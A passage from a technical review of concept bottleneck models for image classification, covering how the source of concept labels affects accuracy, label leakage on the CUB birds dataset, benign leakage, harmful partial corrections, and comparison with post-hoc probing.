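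| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, images that look very different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, in a version that handles text | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

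The trained head is nearly perfect in every row, even where the correct rule does hardly better than guessing, so it must be relying on something in the scores other than their stated meaning. Average concept accuracy is also misleading, because each object has only a few concepts and a model that mostly predicts "absent" can still be right most of the time. Grounding DINO labelled some concepts perfectly, such as "triangle" and "blue", but often missed others that were present.

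Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancel out. Systematic ones do not. If a labelling model marks "boat" in every picture of water, the concept vector for "boat" will come to include water. More precisely, wrong labels leave the concept vectors unharmed if the average of

(assigned label − true label) × feature

is zero for every feature.

The other main failure occurred when the concept images looked different from the task images, which is easier to detect. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets of images using their frozen features. The better it could separate them, the worse the concept vectors transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. This check needs no concept labels for the new task. Some labelling models' very low scores probably overstate the problem for ordinary photographs, because those models were trained on natural images and tested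 on geometric shapes on white backgrounds. That caveat does not apply to the result with random concepts, which comes from real photographs.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

CUB is the standard test for concept bottlenecks, but its concept labels are a weak basis for judging them. Following Koh and colleagues, many studies give all images of a species the same concepts, chosen by majority vote. A network that recognises the species can therefore get every concept right without using the relevant part of the bird. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (October 2026) compared these labels with the original annotations of each image and found that they agree only about 82% of the time. Concept accuracies of around 95% thus count as correct many attributes that the annotator did not see in the photograph.

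They next trained classifiers on the original annotations without the images. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. Only one worker annotated each image, so better labels might raise the 37.5% figure, but the gap is large enough to question where concept models get the rest of their accuracy.

To find out, Saralajew and colleagues trained networks to predict the concepts, froze the concept scores and fitted a linear probe for the species. They compared a ResNet-50, which can use the whole image, with BagNets, convolutional networks whose features each depend on one small patch:

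| Backbone | Patch size in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the ResNet's accuracy seems to come from combining evidence from across the image, which should not be necessary for scoring wing colour. The smaller patches also made the concepts harder to recognise, so the loss of leakage does not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

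Training the concepts before the head helps keep them accurate and limits leakage. When the researchers trained BagNet-33 on concepts and species together, the accuracy of predicting species from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. Keeping the two stages separate, as a frozen backbone does, prevents the final task from reshaping the concepts, but some leakage can remain. The ResNet-50 in the table was trained only on concepts, yet a probe could still predict the species from its scores 72% of the time, partly because the majority-vote labels form a different code for each species.

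Even using small patches did not ensure that the model detected a concept in the right part of the image. With the majority-vote labels, BagNet-33's strongest response was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the head is very useful for identifying the species. Training on each image's own annotations changed these figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already reported that concepts did not seem to correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

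The audit also covered concept embedding models, which give the head a vector for each concept instead of a single score. When the researchers blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the displayed score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and someone reading the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

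### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are rarely complete. If "scales" is missing from the list, a model that relies only on the remaining concepts will not identify reptiles reliably. To be accurate, the model must also use other information, and the aim should be to keep that information from interfering with the concepts. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and the information about each concept stays in the part of the representation that a user would correct.

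Training can encourage this with an extra loss, which is the error on the final task after replacing all predicted concepts with the true ones. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this loss on CUB with only 22 concepts. One model had these 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled activations that could carry any information. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck limited to the 22 concepts, and it predicted the concepts almost as well as that bottleneck. It also responded well to corrections.

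The two models' heads were also similar. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in both. Two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random seeds had 4.5 in common, while the independent model and a leaky model trained without the extra loss had only 2.0 in common. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call one of the two similar models interpretable and not the other.

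In the sparse-head experiments, the largest weights in an ordinary head left out much of what the head used, so the same five concepts may top both lists while hundreds of smaller weights on the unlabelled activations decide many cases. Those activations presumably account for most of the 26-point gain, which the concepts do not explain. The argument is stronger as a practical one, because a partial explanation of an accurate model may well be more useful than a fuller explanation of a model that is wrong half the time, provided the user knows it is partial.

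### When a correct correction makes things worse

With dozens of concepts to check, few users would correct more than a handful. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that such partial corrections can do harm even when the leakage comes arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions for being benign.

Suppose a model should output 1, and its output is the sum of a concept score and a residual computed from the unlabelled activations. The concept is present, but the model scores it at only 0.4, and the residual has learned to add the missing 0.6, so the output is correct. If a user now corrects the concept score to 1, the output becomes 1.6, which makes the prediction worse even though the user was right about the concept.

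Verghese and colleagues looked for this on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 raised the average loss by 0.0198. Adding the loss for full correction turned this into a small improvement of 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a point where the average loss was higher than with no corrections at all. The researchers then added a penalty for every step that makes things worse,

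max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it),

which reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78% throughout.

The 91.2% figure exaggerates the problem because it includes any increase, however small. The largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054, and the new penalty cut that average to 0.0004. The result is more useful as a warning that testing a model with every concept corrected can hide what happens when a user corrects only three.

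Part of the trouble is that related concepts do not change together. A user who changes the wing from brown to black leaves the back brown, a combination the head may never have met. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, dealt with this by adding a small module to a frozen bottleneck that learns how the concepts vary together. When a user corrects concept j, every other concept i moves by

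(covariance of i and j / variance of j) × (corrected value of j − predicted value of j).

On CUB, this raised average accuracy over the course of the corrections from 95.5% to 96.8%. Training the module took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the bottleneck. However, the concepts were the majority-vote ones, so a user who corrects enough of them is in effect giving the model the species.

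### Compared with explaining an end-to-end network afterwards

The alternative is to train a network end to end and explain it later, for example by probing it for concepts. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees that such explanations match how the model reaches its decisions. A bottleneck without a residual guarantees that the decision depends on the image only through the concept scores, but not that each score measures the concept it is named after. On a frozen backbone, the concept vectors are themselves probes added after the backbone is trained, so they have the same limits as other probes.

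The X-ray results of Koh and colleagues suggest that freezing can even be a disadvantage for interpretability. Their networks trained on clinical concepts predicted those concepts with an error of 0.53 to 0.54, while linear probes on a network trained only to grade arthritis had an error of 0.68. This is better evidence than the bird results, because the X-ray concepts differ from image to image within a grade. Like the probes, a post-hoc bottleneck can use only the concepts that the backbone makes available, although it needs far fewer concept labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that an original-style bottleneck needed 20 times as many annotations to do equally well on CUB.

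There is less evidence on whether people do better. Wong and colleagues showed that people can correctly predict a model's output more often when its head is sparse, but they compared two heads on the same features, and the last layer of an end-to-end network can be sparse too. In a user study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, people improved models by giving feedback on the models' concepts, without retraining or any data from the new setting. The other correction studies described here took corrections from the dataset's labels, whereas a real user may misjudge a concept or spend time on one that makes no difference. A test of whether freezing itself helps would need people to work with a frozen and a fine-tuned backbone, both with sparse heads, through several rounds of retraining. The retraining is necessary because only then would it matter that the descriptions of frozen features stay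 valid.
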